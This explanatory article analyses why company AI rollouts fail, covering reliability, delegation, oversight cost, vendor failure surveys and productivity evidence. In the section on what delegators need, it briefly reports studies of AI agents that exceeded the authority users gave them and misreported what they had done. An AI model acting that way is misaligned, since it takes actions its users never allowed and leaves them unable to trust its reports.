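# Failed Company AI Rollouts and What They Show About Delegating Work to AI

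## What it takes to hand work to an AI system

In an AI rollout, a company introduces an AI system into its ordinary work, from a pilot (a limited trial before a decision on general use) to everyday use across the firm. Most recent rollouts involve large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use them to answer customers, write software, summarise documents and handle routine paperwork. Some of these systems become a lasting part of the company's work. Others never get past the pilot, spread through the company without visibly affecting its results, or are rolled back, meaning that the company withdraws or sharply narrows a system already in live use.

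The models have improved quickly throughout. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. In May 2026 it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above sixteen hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. According to a news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

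Many companies have had a more disappointing year. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes large firms that had to change course after their first attempts. In *AI Rollback*, the news agency ANI (2026) relayed a report by the vendor CambrianEdge.ai on businesses that had abandoned AI projects, often because of poor quality, and on many more that saw no meaningful gain in productivity.

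Part of the gap comes from what the tests measure. METR uses self-contained, well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and it compares the models with people who are new to the work. An eight-hour result therefore corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is much less than an experienced employee does in a day. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For the November update, METR also tested work that calls for judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. But much office work is closer to METR's well-specified tasks than to research design, and AI rollouts for that kind of work fail too.

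### Capability, reliability and delegation

A manufacturer might receive a thousand supplier invoices a month. For each one, a clerk finds the matching purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived, assigns the cost to an account and schedules the payment. The company wants an AI system to do this instead.

The company would probably begin by testing the system on last year's invoices, for which it already has the right answers. Suppose the system handles 97 in every 100 correctly. That figure describes its capability, meaning what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Capability is usually reported as an average score on a set of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the word similarly, equating an agent's capability with its performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

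An average error rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of a little over two hours, which means METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks that take an expert between ninety minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The manufacturer should care a great deal whether its three errors in a hundred are concentrated in certain kinds of invoice. If the system always fails on invoices in a foreign currency, the clerk can keep those and hand over the others, but if any invoice might produce an error, no group of them is safe to hand over.

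Reliability is how dependably a system does a task: the same way each time, under ordinary disturbances, with failures that people can foresee and that do limited harm. This definition follows Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who took its four parts from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and who also devised formal measures for each. For the invoices the parts are fairly concrete:

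- **Consistency.** The same invoice, entered twice, should lead to the same payment.
- **Robustness.** A supplier that changes its letterhead or its date format should not throw the system off.
- **Predictability.** The system's stated confidence should be low on the invoices it is likely to get wrong.
- **Safety.** When it does go wrong, a misfiled cost is tolerable and a large payment to a stranger is not.

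Rabanser and colleagues stress that capability does not automatically bring reliability. An old-fashioned program that accepts only one supplier's invoices in one fixed layout can be highly reliable, while a language model that can read almost any invoice may be much less so.

Delegation is the company's decision, and neither kind of test score settles it. Delegating a task means handing it over with the authority to act, so that the person who hands it over no longer does it or follows each step. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as transferring the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also requires someone to take on responsibility for the task, and so be accountable for how it turns out. If the clerk still opens all thousand invoices to see what the system did, the manufacturer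 has bought a capable tool and delegated almost nothing. The opposite mistake would be to hand over the payments because the test score looked good.

### Assistants and agents

Sellers and researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found it used for systems ranging from those that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a workable basic definition of an agent as software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for a user.

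The distinction between assistants and agents is useful for studying rollouts. An assistant answers or drafts on request and leaves a person to decide what to do with the result. An agent uses tools to take several steps towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. For example, a model working as an assistant reads an invoice and drafts an entry for a clerk to approve, while the same model working as an agent looks up the purchase order, posts the entry and sends the payment.

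A company can give an AI system more or less independence. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes a range. Near one end, the system assists a person who keeps control of the process. In the middle, it runs by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Singapore's official guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), distinguishes four arrangements: a person approves every action, approves the significant ones, approves only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount, or only reviews the record afterwards. A company that reports having "deployed agents" could mean any of these arrangements, which carry different risks.

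An error usually does more harm when the system acts than when it drafts, mainly because someone can correct a draft before it has consequences. If a draft entry shows the wrong bank account, the clerk fixes it in a minute. If an agent has already paid that account, the company has to get the money back, pay the real supplier, repair its books and perhaps explain itself to an auditor. Some of this may be impossible. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a basic property of any task. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, so they would put tighter limits on a system's authority to send.

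Mistakes also spread further in an agent's work because each step builds on the last. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads an agent to reorder far too much or too little. In the invoice office, an agent that mistakes one supplier for another with a similar name will then fetch the wrong purchase order and bank details, even if it carries out every later step correctly.

Drafts can still cause harm, because people come to over-trust an automated system that has performed well. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the obstacles to keeping people accountable. A clerk who has approved four hundred correct drafts in a row may not look closely at the next one, and the assistant is then acting as an agent in practice, though no one decided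 that it should.

### What the person who delegates needs

When a company hands its invoices to an AI agent, it has to deliberately supply several things that a manager relies on without much thought when giving the same work to a new employee.

The agent needs a clear task. An experienced clerk can follow the instruction "Process the invoices" because the clerk knows what the company does about a partial delivery, a duplicate or a price slightly above the one agreed. Mittal and colleagues point out that people nearly always give agents short, under-specified instructions, which leave the agent to decide what the request means, which actions to take and what to report back. They collected complaints from online forums and found agents that exceeded the authority their users had given them, and agents that misreported what they had done. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the skill,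 so the remaining complaints were about conduct, which a capability test may miss entirely.

The agent also needs limits on its authority. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, or how far it chooses its own steps. Companies can set the two independently. The manufacturer might let its agent read the supplier file but never change a bank account number, and let it pay matched invoices up to a fixed sum. Larger invoices would go to the clerk. Passing a case to a person by a rule set in advance is called escalation. An agent with narrow permissions can have a fair amount of freedom within them, because the actions open to it are limited.

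Noticing errors is harder. Some parts of the invoice job are easy to check, such as whether the total matches the purchase order. But deciding whether a bill for new machine parts counts as a repair or an investment takes judgment, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one. When Mittal and colleagues asked several dozen experienced users of agents to rate descriptions of failures, the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are perceptions, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that casual monitoring may miss the most serious mistakes.

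This is why an accuracy figure alone cannot show whether a system is ready. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that is right on 80% of cases to argue that readiness depends on whether the company can identify the other 20% and send them to a person, and on what that review costs. The manufacturer's agent, which is 97% accurate, will get about thirty of its thousand invoices wrong every month. If those thirty are among a hundred that the agent marks as doubtful, the clerk only has to check that hundred. If nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the clerk has to check all thousand, and the company may have saved very little.

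Finally, someone has to answer for the result. A clerk who pays the wrong supplier answers to a manager, who answers to the finance director. Software has nothing at stake, and an agent may involve a model developer, a vendor that built the product and a department that configured it, each with some reason to blame the others. IMDA wants companies to divide these responsibilities before the agent goes live. A finance manager who will have to explain a missing payment has a strong reason to ask beforehand how one would be detected.

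### Three candidate causes and a rival explanation

When a rollout fails, three explanations specific to AI deserve attention:

1. **Unreliable models.** The system makes errors too often, too erratically or with too much harm for the company to leave it alone with the work.
2. **Oversight burden.** The human time and money spent instructing, checking, correcting and answering for the AI's work uses up what the AI saves.
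3. **Misaligned incentives.** Managers, staff or vendors gain from deploying, using or reporting on AI in ways that do not serve the company or its customers.

Unreliable models, the cost of checking their work, and managers' incentives overlap as causes of failure, so single-cause explanations are suspect. An erratic model needs more checking, so a failure that appears in the accounts as staff cost may have begun as a reliability problem. Tomašev and colleagues note that in high-stakes work, monitoring an AI can cost so much that a human is cheaper. That could be true even of a system that rarely errs, if the company has no cheap way to confirm its reliability. Incentives can contribute to both problems, since a manager whose bonus depends on launching an agent by December is unlikely to insist on another three months of tests.

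AI rollouts may also fail for the same reasons that IT projects failed long before language models existed, such as poor data, poor integration with existing systems and undefined goals. The same complaints come up now. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reported on firms that had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. Lazzaro concluded from early adopters that companies should run fewer and better-targeted projects, measure outcomes and redesign the work around the new system, advice that could apply to almost any business software of the past few decades.

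The manufacturer could easily fail in this ordinary way. Its supplier file may list the same firm three times under different spellings. The purchase orders may be in an old system that the agent cannot search. Perhaps the finance director wanted fewer clerks, while the purchasing department wanted faster payment and assumed that everyone agreed. A conventional program would have had the same problems, so the project's failure would be almost no evidence about AI. Anyone who blames the model, the effort of checking it or the incentives around it has to show that the project would not have failed anyway.

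A weakness of the rival explanation is that people often work around bad data. A clerk who sees three entries for one supplier asks a colleague which is current, and nobody records that the file had a problem. An agent that lacks the clerk's background and has no instruction to stop and ask may pick the wrong entry and pay it. Because the data are equally poor in both cases but only the agent makes a wrong payment, "bad data" and "unreliable model" can both be fair descriptions of the same failure.

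## How many rollouts fail, and what "fail" means

Surveys of AI failure count several different events, and headlines often don't distinguish between them. MSP Channel's *Nearly half of enterprises report failed AI projects* describes a survey by Fivetran, which sells data software. It found that 42% of enterprises said more than half of their AI projects had run late, underperformed or failed because their data was not ready. That 42% would include a firm whose projects all went live a few months late for that reason but have worked well since.

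At least five outcomes need separate names. For the manufacturer that wants an AI system to process its invoices, they would look like this:

1. **The pilot never reaches live use.** The company tries the system on old invoices, and the trial ends or drags on without a launch.
2. **The company cancels the project.** Someone decides to stop paying for it, perhaps before there has been a pilot at all.
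3. **The company rolls back a live system.** The agent pays suppliers for two months, and then the finance director switches it off or limits it to drafting.
4. **The system runs but misses its target return.** The business case promised two salaries and the system saves one afternoon a week.
5. **The system runs and nobody measures the effect.** The staff like it, but no one recorded how long an invoice took before.

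A project can have more than one of these five outcomes, and some are worse than others. A cheap pilot that ends with a decision not to proceed has arguably served its purpose, and a system that nobody has measured may be working very well. Only a rollback necessarily means that a company trusted a system with live work and then changed its mind.

### The "95%" figure

The best-known failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. According to its summary, 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. Fortune (2025) covered the report that August, and technology shares fell sharply the same week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, named it as one of two supposed reasons for the sell-off.

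Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune gave different numbers, reporting 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. None of the three samples is random. Companies choose which projects to disclose, and executives at AI-minded conferences are probably not typical.

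The 5% that produces the headline appears in a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Subtracting the bottom-right figure in the chart from 100 gives 95%, but that includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked into one but never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did pilot a task-specific tool, three-quarters had not succeeded with it, compared with about a fifth of those that piloted a chatbot. These fractions assume that every percentage in the chart has the same base, which Challapally and colleagues do not spell out. The assumption is probably right, because they report that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is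 close to the chart's 40 divided by 50.

The report's definition of success is also unusual. A task-specific tool counted if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". This excludes a tool in daily use with modest savings, but can include one that an executive praised without any accounts to support the claim. The report also describes the 5% variously as pilots "extracting millions in value", tools that reached production, and enterprises with AI built into their workflows at scale. So the 95% mixes firms that never started, stalled pilots, systems with disappointing returns, and systems whose effect nobody noticed.

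The 5% figure comes from a small sample. Challapally and colleagues say that the chart is based on individual interviews and is only "directionally accurate". If the 52 interviewed organisations are the base, 5% is two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes in 52 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 16%. Some of the pilots with no reported success were also probably still under way, because the research lasted six months and large firms took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation.

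Critics raised several of these points within weeks. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the chart's sample sizes and base are unexplained. He quoted Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had read the document several times without finding where the 95% came from. Werbach observed that a tool without a marked and sustained impact may still have produced some return, and he called on NANDA to publish its data or retract. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) also noted that the definition makes modest returns look like no progress. Raynovich's counter-evidence is weaker than his criticism. His research firm had collected more than 130 cases of companies reporting gains from AI, but he admitted that it had looked for successes.

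NANDA also had something to promote. The project, whose name stands for "Networked Agents and Decentralized AI", designs protocols that let AI agents work together. Its report attributes failure mainly to tools that don't learn or remember, recommends agents that do, and names NANDA's own protocol as part of the solution. Kahn pointed out this incentive but said he saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. He thought the finding was in line with earlier surveys, such as a 2023 survey in which the consultancy Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production. The similarity is partly coincidental, though, because NANDA's figure measures large effects rather than launches.

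The evidence supports only the much more modest finding that, in early 2025, few of the organisations NANDA approached could point to a custom AI tool with a large and lasting effect. That is believable, but it is little help in estimating how often pilots fail, let alone pilots that use the models of late 2026.

### Three in four with a rollback

The most widely quoted rollback figure comes from Sinch (2026), a Stockholm company that sells cloud communications services to businesses. Sinch announced in May that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live AI agent that communicated with customers. The figure was 81% among organisations with "fully mature guardrails" (controls that limit and check what an agent does).

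The sample is much larger than NANDA's. Sinch surveyed 2,527 decision-makers across ten countries and six industries in January 2026, according to its *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All were directly responsible for AI in customer communications at organisations with at least a thousand employees. An independent panel recruited them, and Sinch paid for the research. The survey excluded organisations that were neither using AI for this purpose nor planning to.

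Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) asked whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". A company should have answered yes if this had happened to even one agent at any time. But a company that withdrew an agent because it was slow, expensive or unpopular should have answered no, so the survey may miss some rollbacks.

The 74% also applies only to organisations that had put an agent into live use. Carey (2026) reports in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* that 62% had live agents. If these are the same organisations, about 46% of the whole sample had rolled one back. "Three in four enterprises" therefore overstates the share, even among large enterprises that want this technology.

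Among those who answered, 31% reported a rollback because of leaked personal data, 22% because of invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% because nobody could audit what the agent had done. Another 4% gave a different governance reason. The 16% is a share of everyone who answered, including those with no rollback, although Sinch describes it as a share of rollbacks. As shares of rollbacks, the three main reasons come to roughly 42%, 30% and 22%. Respondents chose these explanations themselves from a short list, which is weaker evidence than a study that traces why a company abandoned a particular system.

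Sinch's remedy is more doubtful than its count of rollbacks. Its *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) calls satisfaction with communications infrastructure the best predictor of successful AI deployment. Carey noted that this conclusion suits Sinch, which sells such infrastructure. The claim rests on a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence about deploying AI. Confidence is a poor measure of success, since 75% of the confident respondents reported a rollback, almost exactly the overall rate.

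### One agent in ten

Suppose a firm runs ten customer-facing agents, withdraws one after it discloses a customer's address, and keeps the other nine running. A survey of firms would include this firm in the 74% that had a rollback, just as if it had withdrawn all ten. A count of agents would show that 10% failed. Both figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to deploy an eleventh agent needs the failure rate for agents.

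The difference grows with the number of agents. If each agent independently has the same chance *p* of being withdrawn, the chance that a firm with *n* agents has at least one rollback is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for two values of *p*.

| Agents per firm | Firms with a rollback, if 5% of agents fail | Firms with a rollback, if 10% of agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
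| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 13 | 49% | 75% |
| 16 | 56% | 81% |
| 28 | 76% | 95% |

Twenty-eight agents per firm is a realistic number. Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reports it as the average among companies surveyed by the automation software vendor, though that count includes agents that don't talk to customers. If each firm has 28 agents, a failure rate of about one agent in twenty would be enough to produce a headline figure like Sinch's, whereas if each firm has only one, three in four would have to fail. Nothing published from Sinch's survey shows which rate is closer to the truth.

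The independence assumption is crude. Agents in one firm often share a model, a customer database and a team, so they will tend to fail together, and a given failure rate among agents will affect fewer firms than the table suggests. But the problem remains, and it will get worse as firms add agents. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them*, cite a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will run more than 150,000 agents within two years. A company with 150,000 agents that withdrew one in a thousand would have 150 rollbacks. By then the share of firms that have "ever" rolled back an agent will be too close to 100% to be informative.

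### Does better governance lead to more rollbacks?

Some interpret the 81% figure for organisations with fully mature guardrails as evidence that governance doesn't help, while others think well-governed firms notice failures that other firms miss. Carey quotes Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, giving some support to both views. Morris said that mature teams would roll back less if governance were the fix, and also that these teams are simply "seeing failures sooner".

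A rollback is a poor measure of whether AI governance works. If a monitoring team catches an agent leaking account details on its first day and shuts it down, that counts as a rollback even though the firm's customers are better off. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) is pessimistic about governance because most organisations had a rollback, although three-quarters put trust, security and compliance among their main areas of AI investment, more than chose AI development itself. To show that governance is useless, Sinch would need to compare the harm that agents did in well-governed and badly governed firms, and it published no such comparison.

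Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*, edited by Gunnar Grosch, a developer advocate at the company, makes the optimistic case. It points out that ordinary monitoring shows whether a system is running but not whether its answers are right, so an agent can tell a customer about a refund policy that no longer exists while every technical indicator looks healthy. Outside analysts tend to agree. Greg Carlucci of Gartner told the trade publication CX Dive that a high rollback rate was almost a positive, because some problems appear only when real customers use the agent. Chuck Gahun of Forrester, another research firm, said the usual difficulties include bad data, missing logs of each step in an agent's work, and wrong answers that cause further errors.

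There is some evidence for this. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, against 69% of business leaders. Technical leaders are presumably better placed to know about rollbacks, so what people can see does affect what they report. But this compares people in different jobs rather than firms with different controls. The optimistic interpretation also implies that mature firms find failures earlier, while they are still small, but the published results don't show how quickly firms found failures or how bad they were. Grosch's article cites a LinkedIn poll in which half the respondents thought an agent's failure would go unnoticed for days or weeks, or until a customer complained, but the poll doesn't separate mature firms from the rest. The article also suggests, without any data, that firms with no rollbacks probably fail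 just as often.

An explanation that fits equally well is that firms with mature controls have deployed more agents for longer. In financial services, Sinch found that each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood that an organisation was at the most advanced level of deployment. In the table above, if one agent in ten fails, the rollback rate is 75% for firms with 13 agents and 81% for firms with 16. Three more agents per firm could therefore account for the whole gap, even if governance made no difference.

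It is also unknown whether firms built their controls before or after a rollback. A firm that withdrew an agent after a serious data leak in 2024 and then built strict controls would appear in the survey as a mature firm with a rollback. Respondents also rated the maturity of their own firms' guardrails. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, but only 18% of the directors and managers who build them did, according to Sinch.

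Cutting spending on governance because of the 81% would be a mistake. Better detection probably explains part of the gap between 74% and 81%, but the survey cannot separate its effect from that of longer exposure or of controls that firms added after something went wrong.

### Abandoned projects and unclear value

SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), published in November, gives "unclear business value" as the reason in its full headline. *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the research firm 3GEM questioned 1,000 IT decision-makers in Britain, the United States and Germany between 21 July and 4 August.

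The published figure again counts firms, so it doesn't show how many projects each firm abandoned or kept. "Unclear" also doesn't mean "absent", and in the same survey 48% said they struggled, or expected to struggle, to measure the return on their agents. Some of the abandoned projects may have been worthless, and others may have been useful in ways nobody had set out to measure. Cancelling could be sensible in both cases, but only the worthless projects are evidence about what agents can do.

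Bacudo also reports that 64% of respondents admitted to moderate or significant overspending on agents, although 81% said they could accurately measure what each agent cost. Only 42% thought they could forecast their future spending. Expectations had been high. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 84% of IT Leaders Trust AI Agents*, an earlier poll of a similar size, found that over 90% believed agents would deliver meaningful business results within 12 to 18 months.

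SnapLogic sells software that connects applications, data and AI agents, and its chief technology officer concluded that enterprises need to connect AI to the right data and applications. Similarly, NANDA, which designs protocols for agents, found a shortage of the right kind of agent, and Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, found a shortage of good communications infrastructure. These diagnoses should carry little weight because each fits the organization's own work, but the counts may be honest and needn't be thrown out. None of these surveys used a representative sample of firms, as some economists' studies of AI at work do.

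A vendor's survey can also report success. Jitterbit's *AI ROI Is Closer Than You Think*, based on a survey the company ran with the polling firm Censuswide, reports that 78% of AI projects already deliver value. Jitterbit sells integration and automation software, which good news about AI presumably helps to sell. Its 78% hardly conflicts with SnapLogic's 54%, because Jitterbit counts successful projects and SnapLogic counts firms that have had a failure. If every firm had three projects and each project had a 78% chance of delivering value, 53% of firms would have at least one that didn't.

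Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports wider access to AI tools and early productivity gains, but also a gap between experimenting with AI and transforming the business. Deloitte earns fees from advising companies on such changes. A company in that gap may have cancelled nothing and have working systems whose returns fall short of its larger ambitions. It would not be counted in a survey of rollbacks or abandoned projects.

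In other figures, a rollout counts as a success only if it meets two conditions. Rike and Buchanan cite research by Benchmarkit in which 85% of enterprises were working on agents but only 5% had put one into production with a meaningful return. That 5% excludes firms with no live agent, and also any firm whose agent handles thousands of routine requests a day but which has never calculated the return.

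### The forecast for 2027

Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, has forecast that more than 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027. Jitterbit (2026) quotes Gartner's reasons as "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". The forecast at least has a clear unit (projects) and a single outcome (cancellation), but it is a prediction by analysts, so it is wrong to cite it as a measured failure rate.

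SnapLogic's result can't show whether Gartner's forecast is accurate, because it gives the share of firms that abandoned a project, not the share of projects abandoned. If each firm surveyed had only one project, then 54% of projects have already been abandoned, well above the forecast. If each had three, with equal and independent chances of abandonment, the figure would be about 23% of projects, well below it. To check the forecast, someone would have to follow a fixed set of projects from their start and decide how to count a project that a company merges into another or quietly stops using.

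Even an accurate forecast of how many projects will be cancelled doesn't measure how much the cancellations will cost. *From Pilot to Profit*, published by Snowflake, which sells data and AI software, found that executives expected about 41% of the agent projects they sponsor to fail over the next three years but reported an average return on investment of 49%. The return is self-reported and the failures are only expected, so the two figures don't cover the same set of projects. Still, a company could have many failures and a positive return if it ends bad projects early and keeps good ones for years. A firm that cancels four in ten pilots after a month each has spent very little on them. If it cancels a system after rebuilding a department around it, it may have lost more than all its other projects earned.

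## Workplace assistants that save time but leave company results unchanged

Many disappointing rollouts are never cancelled. A company buys licences for an AI assistant, and staff use it to tidy emails and summarise meetings. Most of them like it, but the company's financial results for the year are about the same as they would have been without it. This is probably the most common way for a rollout to stall.

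### What executives report

The best evidence on company results comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Its samples are much better than the vendors'. Central banks ran three of the four panels and a university ran the fourth, and each panel aims to represent its national economy. In the American and British panels, recruiters confirmed executives' identities by phone, and nobody was paid to answer.

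About 69% of firms used AI. More than 90% reported that it had not affected employment over the past three years, and 89% reported that it had not affected productivity. Reported productivity gains averaged 0.29% over the full three years.

The 69% covers far more than office assistants, since the list of technologies included robotics, image processing and machine learning for data. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41% of firms. Estimates of adoption vary widely with the question asked. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey that found 18% of businesses using AI in December 2025 and a McKinsey survey that put the share of organisations at 88% that year.

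The 89% seems to include firms that don't use AI, which could hardly report an effect from it. Even if every firm that noticed a difference was an AI user, about 84% of users would have noticed none.

But an executive who reports no effect may have missed a small one. Yotzov and colleagues, whose slides reproduce the question, asked executives how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" and let them answer no impact, an impact of less than 5% in either direction, or a larger one. Someone who suspected a gain of 0.3% might well have chosen "no impact". Few executives could detect such a gain anyway, because changes in orders and staffing move sales per employee by much more in an ordinary year. The 0.29% average is also rough, since it counts every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. The researchers checked that their American and British panels track official figures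 for output and jobs, and that executives forecast their own sales and staffing well. These checks are good evidence that executives know their firms' sales, but not that they can tell how much of a change is due to AI.

Light use makes a small effect plausible. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. About 3,000 American employees who answered a parallel survey averaged 1.8 hours a week. Even if each hour with AI did the work of an hour and a half without it, an employee who used it for 1.8 hours would save 54 minutes, or a little over 2% of a forty-hour week. The company's productivity could rise by that much only if employees spent all the time they saved on something it sells.

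Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and their executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that firms on the same panel now estimate that AI has raised productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years, compared with less than 0.3% in the earlier wave. The Bank of England, which runs the panel, converts this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 and calls the evidence for an AI effect modest.

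Executives expect more over the next three years, with an average productivity gain of 1.4%, although 60% still expect none. American executives expect the largest gain, 2.3%. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, American employees expect only 0.9%.

Official output data for Britain suggest the same. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) finds that information and communications, the sector that produces AI, contributed most to productivity growth in 2023–25. If assistants were transforming ordinary offices, the gains should appear in the industries that buy them. However, the economist aleximas, in a running review of the research titled *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI gains in aggregate data by March 2026. But growth in a whole economy has many causes and can't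 show whether a typical buyer of office assistants has benefited.

### Wide but shallow adoption

Most firms have spent little on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. The medians per employee were $357 and $258, respectively. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of spending at the smaller firms and 54% at the larger ones, with the rest going to other items, including hardware and in-house software. The researchers describe AI adoption at these firms as widespread but shallow.

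The pattern extends beyond rich countries. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, surveyed 1,666 emerging-market firms and found that 71% used AI, but most of those had not gone beyond experiments or limited use (Nordqvist, 2026, *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*).

A firm that spends $300 a year per employee on an AI assistant has little reason to cancel. At a labour cost of $40 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if each employee saves about ten minutes a week and does something equally useful with them. That is so little time that a finance director might reasonably assume employees save it, without ever checking. The low price also means that nobody has much reason to reorganise a department around the tool.

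In the CFO survey, Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025 and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and headcount. Smaller firms reported a gain of about 1.7% in output per worker but only 0.5% in revenue, with headcount almost unchanged. Larger firms reported gains of about 2.1% and 1.0%. If the same number of people at the smaller firms really produced 1.7% more, one would expect revenue to rise by more than 0.5%.

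The researchers think the missing revenue will probably arrive later, and that some of the gain is better quality that customers haven't yet paid for. They also suggest that executives think of productivity more broadly than revenue divided by staff. Executives may also see people finishing tasks faster and count the saved time as output, even though it has gone into something else. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and all could be partly right.

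Firms that invested in AI mainly to sell more seem to have done better than firms that invested to save effort. Firms that rated product development as a very important motive had implied productivity gains in 2025 about 0.8 percentage points higher than other firms. The difference was about the same for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Wanting to produce more efficiently or cut labour costs had no detectable link with gains that year. This is partly because the measure subtracts headcount growth from revenue growth. A new product raises revenue directly, but an hour saved in the accounts office changes neither revenue nor headcount until someone uses it to make a sale or the firm employs fewer people.

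### Trials of office assistants

Firms readily report that AI saves their staff time, as they did in recent British Chambers of Commerce research described in Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Trials can test such reports, though many trials also rely on what staff say.

The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that staff estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. If those estimates are right, the saving is nearly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which across 20,000 people would be like hiring more than 1,100 extra civil servants. But staff estimates can't show that departments got anything like that much extra work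 done.

The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at Copilot, handing out 1,000 licences in the same months and combining staff reports with a small set of timed tasks. Its 2025 evaluation found that people with the assistant wrote summaries faster and better, but did spreadsheet analysis more slowly and less well. Staff again reported saving time, mostly on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that this had made it more productive. Copilot may still have had an effect, since measuring productivity was not the evaluation's main aim and a government department has no sales to count. In a fourteen-week trial at the Australian Treasury in 2024, the 218 participating staff used Copilot less than they had expected to.

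A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because chance decides who gets the tool, so keen volunteers can't distort the comparison. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues ran one with more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms, published as *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they measured behaviour from software records rather than people's own estimates. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the assistant spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

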